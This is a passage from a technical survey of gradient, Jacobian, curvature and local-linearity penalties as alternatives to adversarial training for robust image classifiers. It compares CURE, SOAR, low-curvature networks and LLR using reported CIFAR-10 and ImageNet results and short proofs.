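Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) compared the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained Wide ResNets with 36.5 million weights on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. The Jacobian penalty used one random projection, and adversarial training used PGD-7 with an ℓ2 budget. They chose two penalty strengths so that loss on clean validation images roughly matched that of two adversarially trained networks.

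| Training | Clean | ℓ2, 80/255 | ℓ2, 320/255 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| PGD-7, ℓ2, 80/255 | 90.34% | 75.14% | 20.44% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| Jacobian penalty, weaker | 85.41% | 58.96% | 3.32% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| PGD-7, ℓ2, 320/255 | 76.04% | 67.57% | 58.29% | 59.05% | 38.40% |
| Jacobian penalty, stronger | 78.93% | 61.41% | 8.35% | 42.22% | 11.23% |

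The stronger penalty came within about 6 points of adversarial training at the smaller ℓ2 budget but fell 50 points behind at the larger one. Under ℓ∞ attack it trailed by 17 points at 4/255 and by 27 at 8/255, even though neither method had trained for that norm. The weaker penalty was less accurate than its adversarially trained counterpart on clean images as well. Noack and colleagues averaged accuracy over three random restarts of the attack. Counting an image as misclassified if any restart succeeds would lower all the accuracies under attack.

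Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference gradient penalty had achieved 41.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. They used a different network and different attacks, so the results are hard to compare, but the 30-point gap is large. One plausible reason for it is that their method measured the loss a short step away from the image, whereas a Jacobian penalty uses only derivatives at the image itself.

Networks with smaller Jacobians were not always more robust. Noack and colleagues also trained networks to align the correct class's row of J with a saliency map, an image showing which pixels matter most to an adversarially trained network. These networks had larger Jacobian norms than the penalized ones but were more robust, with 18.78% accuracy at 8/255 and the same clean accuracy as the network trained with the stronger penalty. On MNIST, scrambling the saliency maps reduced robustness even though it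 also made the gradients smaller. The method needs a robust network to supply the maps, so it is not a substitute for adversarial training, but the results support the ImageNet finding that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) explains why shrinking J can also improve its direction. Near an image x, a ReLU network computes Jx + b for some offset b. Any part of J perpendicular to x contributes nothing to the output at x, so the ordinary loss never removes it, but an attacker can change the output by perturbing x in that direction. For example, suppose the image is (1, 0) and the difference between two logits is x₁ + 3x₂. The difference at the image is 1 and the decision boundary is 0.32 away. Dropping the term 3x₂ leaves the difference at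 1 and moves the boundary to a distance of 1.

They assume the data are sparse enough for the network to adjust its loss at each training point independently. They prove that, with a fixed limit on ‖J‖_F² plus the squared length of b, the loss is lowest when every row of J is a multiple of x. This solution is also the most robust among linear classifiers with a limited offset. The theorem treats the network's linear formula at x as if it held everywhere. It does not cover perturbations that leave the linear region containing x, where a ReLU network switches to a different formula.

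The training method GrokAlign is the Frobenius penalty with one random projection. Its main purpose is to shorten grokking, the long delay that sometimes separates high training accuracy from high test accuracy. On a small subset of MNIST, it cut the delay from 2,070 epochs to 329.

A separate test combined PGD training with Jacobian penalties of different strengths on 1,000 digits. With weak penalties, the norm of J grew during training. Strong penalties drove J to zero, but accuracy collapsed because a network whose outputs don't change near its inputs can do little to distinguish the classes. Raising the penalty weight therefore cannot keep improving robustness indefinitely. The paper's PGD results on tabular data, where attack success fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, come from a kernel method with a modified starting point and provide little evidence about penalized networks.

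*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only the longest row of J, which is the gradient of the steepest logit. The method estimates the length of every row using random sign vectors, picks the longest and computes that row exactly. An earlier iterative method can settle on the wrong row. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), it would return a length of 1 instead of 3 in about 20% of runs. In image classification, networks trained with the new penalty generalized better than those trained with earlier Jacobian penalties, but the adversarial attacks the paper highlights are on recommender systems.

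*DREG* (2026) again penalizes each layer separately. It multiplies the squared length of each neuron's weight vector by the squared slope of its activation function. With ReLU, that slope is 0 or 1, so the penalty amounts to weight decay on the neurons active for the current input.

*ROAD* (2026) applies the random projection to training image generators, where a second network, the critic, produces many scores for each image. The usual penalty acts on the gradient of the average score. If the individual gradients cancel, that penalty is zero even though every score is sensitive to the input. *ROAD* therefore penalizes the full Jacobian.

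## Penalizing the curvature of the loss

A small slope at a training image protects the network only if the slope stays small nearby. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial training sharply reduces curvature, and they designed a penalty called CURE to reduce it directly. CURE achieved much of the robustness of adversarial training, but later work suggests that low curvature helps little unless the slope is small too.

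### What adversarial training does to curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary ResNet-18 networks on DeepFool examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They calculated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images, before and after fine-tuning. The original networks had a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones. Fine-tuning made the large ones much smaller.

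Fine-tuning with the curvature penalty also made weak attacks almost as effective as strong ones. At a budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already points towards the worst perturbation, so further steps add little.

This result is compatible with the earlier claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. A linear function is vulnerable only if its slope is large.

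*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the clean accuracy. This is useful independent evidence because the boundary and the loss can curve differently. In the toy model with two inputs, the boundary is a straight line, but the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is 4.92.

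### Bounds on the smallest fooling perturbation

A quadratic model of the loss shows why high curvature should reduce robustness. Let g be the input gradient, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (assumed positive) and u its eigenvector, with length 1. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the prediction. With two classes and cross-entropy, the prediction changes when the loss reaches ln 2, so c = ln 2 − ℓ(x). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that the smallest ℓ2 perturbation r that fools this quadratic model satisfies

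(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

To prove the lower bound, write α for the length of r. Because r fools the model, it raises the loss by at least c:

c ≤ g·r + ½ rᵀHr ≤ ‖g‖α + ½να².

The second inequality holds because g·r is largest when r points along the gradient, and rᵀHr is at most να². Therefore ½να² + ‖g‖α − c is at least zero. This expression is negative at α = 0 and has one positive root, so α must be at least that root, which is the lower bound.

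The upper bound comes from an attacker who moves only along u, in the direction that raises the loss. This attacker succeeds with a perturbation of that length, so the smallest successful perturbation cannot be longer.

Suppose that ‖g‖ = 1, c = 1 and |g·u| = 0.5. Increasing the curvature then brings the nearest adversarial example closer:

| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
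| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The gradient matters too. With zero curvature, a gradient of length 3 gives a lower bound of 0.33, slightly worse than the 0.36 for a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 10. If the curvature stays at 10, shrinking the gradient from 1 to 0 raises the lower bound only to 0.45.

The two bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to u. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

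However, these bounds apply to the quadratic model and guarantee nothing about the network. In the toy model, g and u are parallel, so both bounds equal 0.205. The true distance to the decision boundary is 0.2, because the loss rises slightly faster than its quadratic approximation.

### From squared eigenvalues to a single direction

CURE begins with the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which penalizes positive and negative curvature alike. If z is a random vector whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then

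λ₁² + … + λ_d² = E‖Hz‖².

The component of z along each eigenvector also has variance 1, and H multiplies that component by the eigenvalue. Finite differences give the product without building H:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h.

Random directions are inefficient when only a few eigenvalues are large. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has on average 1/3,072 of its squared length along u. The gradient has about 18% there even before fine-tuning, going by the average cosine of 0.43, which is about 570 times as much. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore used one direction, z = sign(∇ℓ(x)), scaled to length 1. The gradient itself gave almost the same results, but they preferred its sign because they were testing against ℓ∞ attacks. The final penalty is

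‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

and the penalty weight absorbs the factor 1/h². Training still has to differentiate through the input gradients, as in double backpropagation.

The step h must be finite for ReLU networks, because the Hessian of each logit is zero almost everywhere. Converting logits to probabilities still gives the loss some curvature, but this curvature vanishes as predictions become confident. A finite step can cross kinks, as with the finite-difference gradient penalty. For the earlier ReLU neuron, whose slope jumps from 0 to 2 at x = 0.95, a step of 0.005 from x = 0.94 gives a curvature of 0, while a step of 0.1 gives an average curvature of 20.

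The reported step size is ambiguous. The paper gives h = 1.5 and pixel values from 0 to 255, so a step would move each CIFAR-10 pixel by only 0.03 of a level. If the values ran from 0 to 1, the same h would move each pixel by about 7 levels, close to the attack budget of 8. The larger step seems more likely, since the stated purpose of a finite h is to measure changes across a neighbourhood.

### CURE compared with adversarial training

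Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with CURE for 20 epochs after ordinary training, increasing h gradually over the first five. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
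| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE trailed by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger one. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 reached 28.4% under PGD-10 at the larger budget of 12/255, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also about two points lower.

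The team suggested two explanations for the shortfall. Adversarial training may control third- and higher-order effects that a curvature penalty misses, or the team may have chosen a poor step size and penalty weight. They did not test either explanation.

To check for gradient masking, they attacked the WideResNet with SPSA, which uses the network's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs instead of its gradients. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA and 41.1% under PGD with 40 or 100 steps. If uninformative gradients had caused PGD to miss adversarial examples, SPSA should have found many of them, but it did better than PGD on only a few images. The check predates AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy could still be noticeably lower.

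CURE needs only 20 epochs of fine-tuning and computes its penalty with two backward passes, whereas a strong attack takes around ten. But Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, could not reproduce its results with either a public implementation or their own.

### Low curvature with and without a small gradient

CURE does not penalize the size of the gradient, so its penalty is zero for an exactly linear loss, however steep. But in practice CURE shrinks the gradient too. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The average gradient norm on test images was 19.66 after ordinary training and 8.86 with either CURE or a plain gradient penalty. The gradient penalty reduced the Hessian norm more than CURE did, from 6,062 to 777, compared with 979 for CURE.

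Cross-entropy links the two quantities. The Hessian of the loss is

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + (curvature of the logits, weighted by p − y),

so a smaller Jacobian reduces both the gradient and the first part of the Hessian. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had concluded from CURE that lower curvature is what makes adversarial training work. Their experiment cannot establish that if CURE also makes the gradient smaller.

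Srinivas and colleagues separated the two by defining normalized curvature as the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. They proved that a network's normalized curvature is at most a weighted sum of the curvatures of its layers, where the weights depend on the layers' slopes. Training can therefore limit curvature everywhere without computing any input derivatives. Their low-curvature networks have three modified components:

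- The activation function is ln((1 + e^(βu))/2)/β, a softplus shifted to pass through zero. It approaches the straight line u/2 as β goes to 0 and ReLU as β grows. Each layer learns its own β, and the training loss penalizes large values.
- Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so the layer cannot lengthen any change in its input.
- Batch normalization has a learned limit on how much it can amplify its input, and the training loss penalizes high limits.

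The table compares these networks with several alternatives, including adversarial training with PGD-3 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. The last two accuracy columns give results under ℓ2 PGD attacks.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Clean | ℓ2, 0.1 | ℓ2, 0.2 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 100 |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% | 160 |
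| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 500 |
| PGD-3 | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 500 |

Cutting normalized curvature by about three quarters raised robust accuracy by only about 2 points, because the gradient stayed large. The gradient penalty raised it by more than 20 points. Once the gradient was small, lowering curvature added 2.3 points at a perturbation budget of 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2. The Taylor expansion predicts a larger gain at the larger budget, because the effect of curvature grows with the square of the perturbation's size.

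These budgets are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every CIFAR pixel by one level is an ℓ2 change of 0.22, and changing each by 8 levels is 1.74. Curvature might therefore matter more at the usual budgets than it does here.

Srinivas and colleagues also used targeted APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. The low-curvature network scored 23.7%, the gradient penalty 50.3%, the two together 52.5%, and adversarial training 55.2%. CURE scored 50.1% alone and 60.8% with a gradient penalty. The combination beat adversarial training by 5.7 points but lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy. This is the best result for penalizing gradient and curvature together, but the attack budget is missing from the results table, and the adversarial baseline used only three steps.

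Changing only the activation function lowered normalized curvature to 57, further than all three modifications did together, while spectral normalization alone did not lower it at all. Since spectral normalization also takes the most compute of the three, it is probably not worth using on a ResNet-18. Gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, with or without a gradient penalty, so the size of a gradient or Hessian penalty during training may greatly understate the network's sensitivity on new images. Normalized curvature was nearly the same on both sets of images.

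A strong penalty on β could also make the activation too smooth. The range that Yu and colleagues found best for adversarial training corresponds to β between 16 and 40 here.

### Penalizing the gradient and the Hessian together

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) explicitly penalizes both the gradient and the Hessian. For each wrong class, its Cross-Hölder penalty takes the difference between the correct logit and the wrong one, then adds the norm of that difference's gradient to the operator norm of its Hessian (the spectral norm, for ℓ2 attacks). Without the Hessian term, the penalty reduces to the cross-Lipschitz penalty.

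The operator norm is the largest value of ‖Hv‖ over all directions v of length 1, so training has to search for the worst direction. Mustafa and colleagues took ten gradient steps for each wrong class, which is 90 steps per image when there are ten classes. This brings back the inner search that penalties are supposed to avoid. The method also needs smooth activations, because it computes exact Hessian products, which are zero for the logits of a ReLU network.

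The penalty comes from a lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, which uses the largest curvature within a given radius. Training measures curvature only at the image, so it does not produce a certificate. Mustafa and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Networks trained with it were more robust than those trained with the cross-Lipschitz penalty on Fashion-MNIST and at larger perturbation budgets on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, they were less robust than adversarially trained networks except at the largest budgets. Mustafa and colleagues did not report results on colour photographs.

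SOAR, the method of Ma and colleagues, puts the gradient and Hessian into a single matrix M. Its top-left block is H, its last row and column contain the gradient g, and its bottom-right entry is 1. Appending a 1 to the perturbation gives the second-order change in loss as

g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ = ½ (δ, 1)ᵀ M (δ, 1) − ½.

Finding the exact maximum for an ℓ∞ budget is NP-hard. SOAR instead allows any perturbation in the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains the ℓ∞ region, whose radius is ε√d for d inputs. The rise in loss is then at most ½(dε² + 1) times the spectral norm of M, minus ½. Training replaces the spectral norm with the length of Mz for one random vector z, using a finite difference for the Hessian part. (The paper equates the average of this length with the Frobenius norm of M. The average can be up to 20% smaller, so the printed formula is not strictly an upper bound.)

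The larger ℓ2 ball makes the estimate loose. At the end of training, the highest loss PGD found in this ball was about 20, compared with 7 within the ℓ∞ budget.

Computing the penalty at clean images led to severe gradient masking. The network became 99.99% confident on average, which made both its gradient and its Hessian vanish. It had 89.24% accuracy under white-box PGD-20 but only 2.86% on examples transferred from an undefended network. Ma and colleagues responded by using half the budget for a random start and one attack step, then computing both the loss and the penalty at the resulting point, which makes this form of SOAR partly single-step adversarial training.

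The table shows results for a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10. The first-order version uses the same attacked starting point but penalizes only the gradient.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20, 8/255 | Targeted APGD-DLR, 8/255 | Targeted APGD-DLR, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 80.64% | 42.86% | 38.99% | 60.11% |
| First-order version | 65.84% | 32.28% | 27.56% | 46.91% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 18.25% | 52.64% |

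SOAR appeared to beat adversarial training by 13 points under PGD-20, but it was 21 points behind under targeted APGD-DLR. At 8/255, it was also less robust than its first-order version. Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy loss, may still mask gradients, or may rely on an approximation that fails at larger budgets. The smaller gap at 4/255 fits the last explanation, but the sharp drop from PGD-20 to APGD-DLR suggests gradient masking.

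SOAR did not save time either. An epoch on a WideResNet took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 for PGD-10 training. SOAR also failed to make networks with batch normalization meaningfully robust, so the team removed those layers from the ResNet-10.

### Other ways to use or reduce curvature

Recent methods mostly avoid an explicit Hessian penalty. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) uses curvature to choose the step size for single-step adversarial training, without penalizing the curvature or the gradient. It compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after the step, using gradients that training already computes. If the slope has halved, a quadratic model puts the maximum at twice the step length, so later attacks can go further. If the slope has reversed, the attack has overshot the maximum and later steps should be shorter.

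A larger learning rate can also reduce curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proves that, under idealized conditions near convergence, stochastic gradient descent with a larger learning rate finds solutions whose input Hessians have smaller top eigenvalues on average. Raising the learning rate takes almost no extra computation, but the paper aims to stabilize maps of which pixels influence a prediction and does not establish that robust accuracy improves.

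*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how quickly the size of a function's input derivatives grows with their order. Multiplying the function by a constant does not change this rate, so a network can have a low rate and a large gradient. On MNIST and a two-dimensional toy dataset, penalizing the rate gave flatter functions and better-calibrated confidence than sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for flat regions of the loss as the weights vary. Since the rate does not depend on the size of the gradient, the results for low-curvature networks suggest that penalizing the rate would need to be combined with a gradient penalty to provide much robustness.

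## Penalizing departures from local linearity

CURE estimates curvature from one step in one direction, so the loss can still bend sharply elsewhere within the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) penalized the largest departure from linearity within the budget, a method they called the local linearity regularizer (LLR). Training has to search for that departure, so LLR lies between a pure penalty and adversarial training, but the search can be short. On ImageNet, LLR with a two-step search beat a 30-step adversarial training baseline in a fifth of the training time.

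### The local linearity error and its bound

For a perturbation δ, the error of the first-order prediction is

E(δ) = |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

The local linearity error is the largest such error within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E(δ).

Qin and colleagues proved that for any differentiable loss and any δ within the budget,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The proof adds and subtracts the first-order term:

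ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δ·∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)].

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the bracket's absolute value is at most γ by definition.

In the toy model with two inputs and a budget of 0.1, the clean loss is 0.313, the slope adds at most 0.188, and the largest linearity error, γ, is 0.053. Their sum, 0.554, is exactly the adversarial loss, because the same perturbation maximizes both the slope's contribution and the linearity error. In a deep network, the two maxima can lie at different points, and the bound is then looser.

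The bounds behind CURE apply to a quadratic model of the loss, whereas this bound applies to the network itself. It still doesn't provide a certificate in practice, because a gradient search may miss the largest error and so gives only a lower bound on γ.

### The LLR objective and its search

LLR minimizes the average over the training data of

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ\*·∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ\* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is worst, and λ and μ are weights. Each training step works as follows:

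1. Compute the loss and the input gradient at the clean image.
2. Choose a random δ within the budget.
3. Take a few gradient steps that increase E(δ), clipping δ to the budget after each one.
4. Use the final δ as δ\*, compute the objective, and update the weights.

Up to sign, the gradient of E(δ) is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x). The second term stays fixed during the search, so each step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in PGD. The random start is necessary because E and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, so a search that started there would never move. Networks with batch normalization use the clean batch's statistics for the perturbed images, so that γ compares two values of the same function.

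The weight update must also differentiate ∇ℓ(x), which requires double backpropagation. By a rough count, a two-step search takes about as much computation per batch as five ordinary forward and backward passes. This is the same as PGD-4 adversarial training, while PGD-30 takes 31 passes.

The search uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate's step, with a step size of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is larger than the full width of the allowed range at 8/255, which is 0.063. The first step would then move almost every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, much as FGSM does.

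The second term of the objective is weaker than the bound requires. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) asked why this term uses δ\* instead of the gradient norm. An attacker can choose any δ, so the linear term can raise the loss by up to ε times the dual norm of the gradient. If δ\* is perpendicular to the gradient, the second term is zero however steep the loss is. Even with λ = μ = 1, the objective therefore bounds the loss at δ\* but not the adversarial loss.

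Another reviewer asked why minimizing an upper bound should work better than minimizing the adversarial loss directly. One plausible reason is that the two objectives respond differently when a short search fails to raise the loss. Suppose the gradient predicts that an FGSM step will raise the loss by 2, but the step leaves the loss unchanged. Single-step adversarial training then measures no increase in loss, so it encourages the network to develop misleading gradients. LLR penalizes the linearity error, which is 2 in this case.

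### Whether a small γ is enough

A steep straight line has a γ of zero, so low γ cannot guarantee robustness for every loss function. Qin and colleagues argue that it nearly does for cross-entropy, provided the clean loss is also low. They write

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀGδ + r(δ), with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It is the part of the input Hessian that remains when the logits change linearly with the input, and r(δ) is the error of this approximation. Rearranging gives

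½ δᵀGδ ≤ γ + |r(δ)|.

The next step is to relate G to the slope. Let Δz = Jδ be the first-order change in the logits, and let m be the average of these changes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Then

δ·∇ℓ = m − Δz_y and δᵀGδ = sum over classes c of p_c(Δz_c − m)²,

where y is the correct class. The sum on the right is a variance. One of its terms is p_y(Δz_y − m)², which equals p_y(δ·∇ℓ)², and none of the others can be negative. Therefore

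|δ·∇ℓ| ≤ √((2/p_y)(γ + |r(δ)|)).

Qin and colleagues reach the same bound by factoring the matrix. In the toy model at a budget of 0.1, the bound on the slope's contribution is 0.397, about twice the true value of 0.188.

The argument requires the network to give the correct class a reasonable probability. The factor 2/p_y is 2.2 at a probability of 0.9 but 200 at 0.01, so the bound is weak for images the network gets badly wrong. The argument also requires r(δ) to be negligible. A network's logits could in principle curve in a way that cancels the curvature of the cross-entropy, leaving a steep, perfectly linear loss. γ would then be zero, and r(δ) would be as large as the term it cancels.

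The square root makes the bound weak even when both assumptions hold. With p_y = 0.9 and r(δ) = 0, limiting the slope's contribution to 0.1 requires a γ of 0.0045.

Cross-entropy also allows a simpler argument that needs neither assumption, because it is never negative. Suppose δ moves down the slope as far as the budget allows. The linear prediction falls by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗, and the true loss is at most γ above the prediction, so

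0 ≤ ℓ(x) − ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ + γ.

Hence the slope can add at most ℓ(x) + γ to the loss, so a network with low clean loss and low γ at an image must also have a small gradient there. The adversarial loss is at most 2(ℓ(x) + γ). In the toy model this bound is 0.73, and the true adversarial loss is 0.554.

Experiments with γ as the only penalty are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 49.4% with γ alone and 51.1% with both terms. On ImageNet at 4/255, adding the second term made a larger difference, raising robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0% and clean accuracy from 71.4% to 72.7%. The simpler bound may explain the larger gain. Even the better ImageNet network misclassified more than a quarter of clean images, so its clean loss was probably high, and the bound then allows a steep slope even when γ is small.

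### Training with one or two search steps

Qin and colleagues arrived at γ by studying why adversarial training fails when its search is too short. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 PGD steps and measured γ on the training images with a separate 50-step search.

With one or two steps, γ was on the order of 10, and with four or more it was on the order of 0.1. A cross-entropy loss of 10 means that the correct class has a probability of about 0.00005, so a departure of that size is enough to turn a confident correct prediction into a confident mistake. Robust accuracy also changed abruptly, from 0% with one or two steps to 45.9% with four and 46.1% with sixteen.

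They then trained a slightly narrower network with LLR, using equally short searches and γ as the only penalty. Their strongest attack targeted each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 random restarts per class.

| Training | Search steps | Clean | Strongest attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| LLR, γ only | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
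| LLR, γ only | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

On test images, the two-step LLR network had γ values similar to those of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. Attacks on the two-step adversarially trained network produced perturbations that looked like random noise, which often indicates gradient masking, but attacks on the LLR network did not.

LLR therefore works with a shorter search, but one step was still too few. A longer search also made the network more robust. The 49.4% result for γ alone came from the same architecture, for which Qin and colleagues normally used ten steps. Clean accuracy for that result fell to 84.75%.

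LLR saves less computation than its number of steps suggests, because it also requires double backpropagation. Two-step LLR takes roughly as much computation as four-step adversarial training, which reached 45.9% robust accuracy and 87.7% clean accuracy on the slightly wider network. With roughly equal computation, LLR's main advantage in these runs was nearly three points of clean accuracy. LLR's best CIFAR-10 result was slightly above the other defences in the paper, but it used 15 search steps, more than twice as many as PGD-7.

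Single-step adversarial training does not always collapse. RobustBench lists two networks from papers on fast adversarial training that reach 43.2% and 43.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### ImageNet

The largest speed-up came on ImageNet, where Qin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 networks on 128 TPUv3 cores. With a perturbation radius of 4/255, 110 epochs took 7 hours with two-step LLR and 36 hours with 30-step adversarial training. The comparison also included a network with extra layers that remove noise from its internal features. The attack maximized the gap between the highest logit among the wrong classes and the logit of the correct class, with 20 random restarts.

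| Budget | Training | Search steps | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Adversarial training, denoising layers | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training, denoising layers | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

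At 4/255, LLR beat ordinary adversarial training by 7.3 points under attack and 3.5 points on clean images. Qin and colleagues tested only the first 1,000 images of the test set, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 points per figure, too small to explain the difference under attack. They left out the attack that targets every wrong class because, with 1,000 classes, it could take several days even on 50 graphics processors.

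Linearity may not have caused the whole improvement. The LLR networks used softplus activations, since the method assumes a smooth loss. The paper says its CIFAR-10 baselines used softplus too, but is less clear about the ImageNet ones. Xie and colleagues later trained ResNet-152 networks with single-step adversarial training. Under PGD-200 at the same budget, these networks got 39.4% accuracy with ReLU and 46.0% with SiLU. The SiLU network also had 73.9% clean accuracy, slightly more than LLR's.

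The activation function alone can therefore produce a gain nearly as large as the one Qin and colleagues credited to LLR. If their baseline already used softplus, it was probably poorly tuned, since a form of adversarial training that needs much less compute did better. The fivefold speed-up also depends on comparing LLR with a 30-step search. Xie and colleagues used a larger network, EfficientNet-L1, to raise the best result at 4/255 from LLR's 47.0% to 58.6%.

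At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLR's robust accuracy was no better than that of two baselines trained by other researchers, and its clean accuracy was 12.9 and 15.6 points lower than theirs. Quadrupling the budget makes the second-order part of the linearity error 16 times as large, so keeping the loss nearly linear restricts the network much more.

The training schedule may have contributed too. Qin and colleagues report raising the budget gradually to 16/255 over 90 epochs but training for only 55. If both numbers are right and the increase was steady, training ended at a budget of about 10/255.

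They suggest that 16/255 is too large for a meaningful test. In one of their examples, the attack erased the kerb beside a bobsled track and added faint objects to the white background. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, after looking at a few randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The perturbations were visible at 16/255 but did not clearly change what a person would see in the photographs. Neither paper includes a study with human participants.

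### AutoAttack results

LLR was the only published defence whose reported accuracy AutoAttack failed to lower. Qin and colleagues reported 52.81% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Croce and Hein measured 52.84% on the same network. Qin and colleagues had already used a more thorough attack than AutoAttack, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

The individual attacks show little sign of gradient masking. LLR's accuracy was 55.7% under APGD-CE, 52.85% under targeted APGD-DLR and 60.0% under the gradient-free Square Attack. SOAR's accuracy, by contrast, fell 38 points between PGD-20 and targeted APGD-DLR. On RobustBench, LLR now ranks 69th of 99 entries, and many of the networks above it are larger or trained on extra data. Croce and Hein did not test an LLR network on ImageNet, so the 47.0% reported there still comes from the original attack.

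### Replacing the search with random points

LLR resembles adversarial training because it searches for δ, so an obvious way to save time is to measure the linearity error at a random δ instead. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried this with a squared error in a comparison of single-step methods. On a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the random version of LLR had 42.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 46.95% for PGD-10 adversarial training. At 16/255, the figures were 16.9% and 24.8%. The random version also had lower clean accuracy, by 4 points at 8/255 and 17 points at 16/255.

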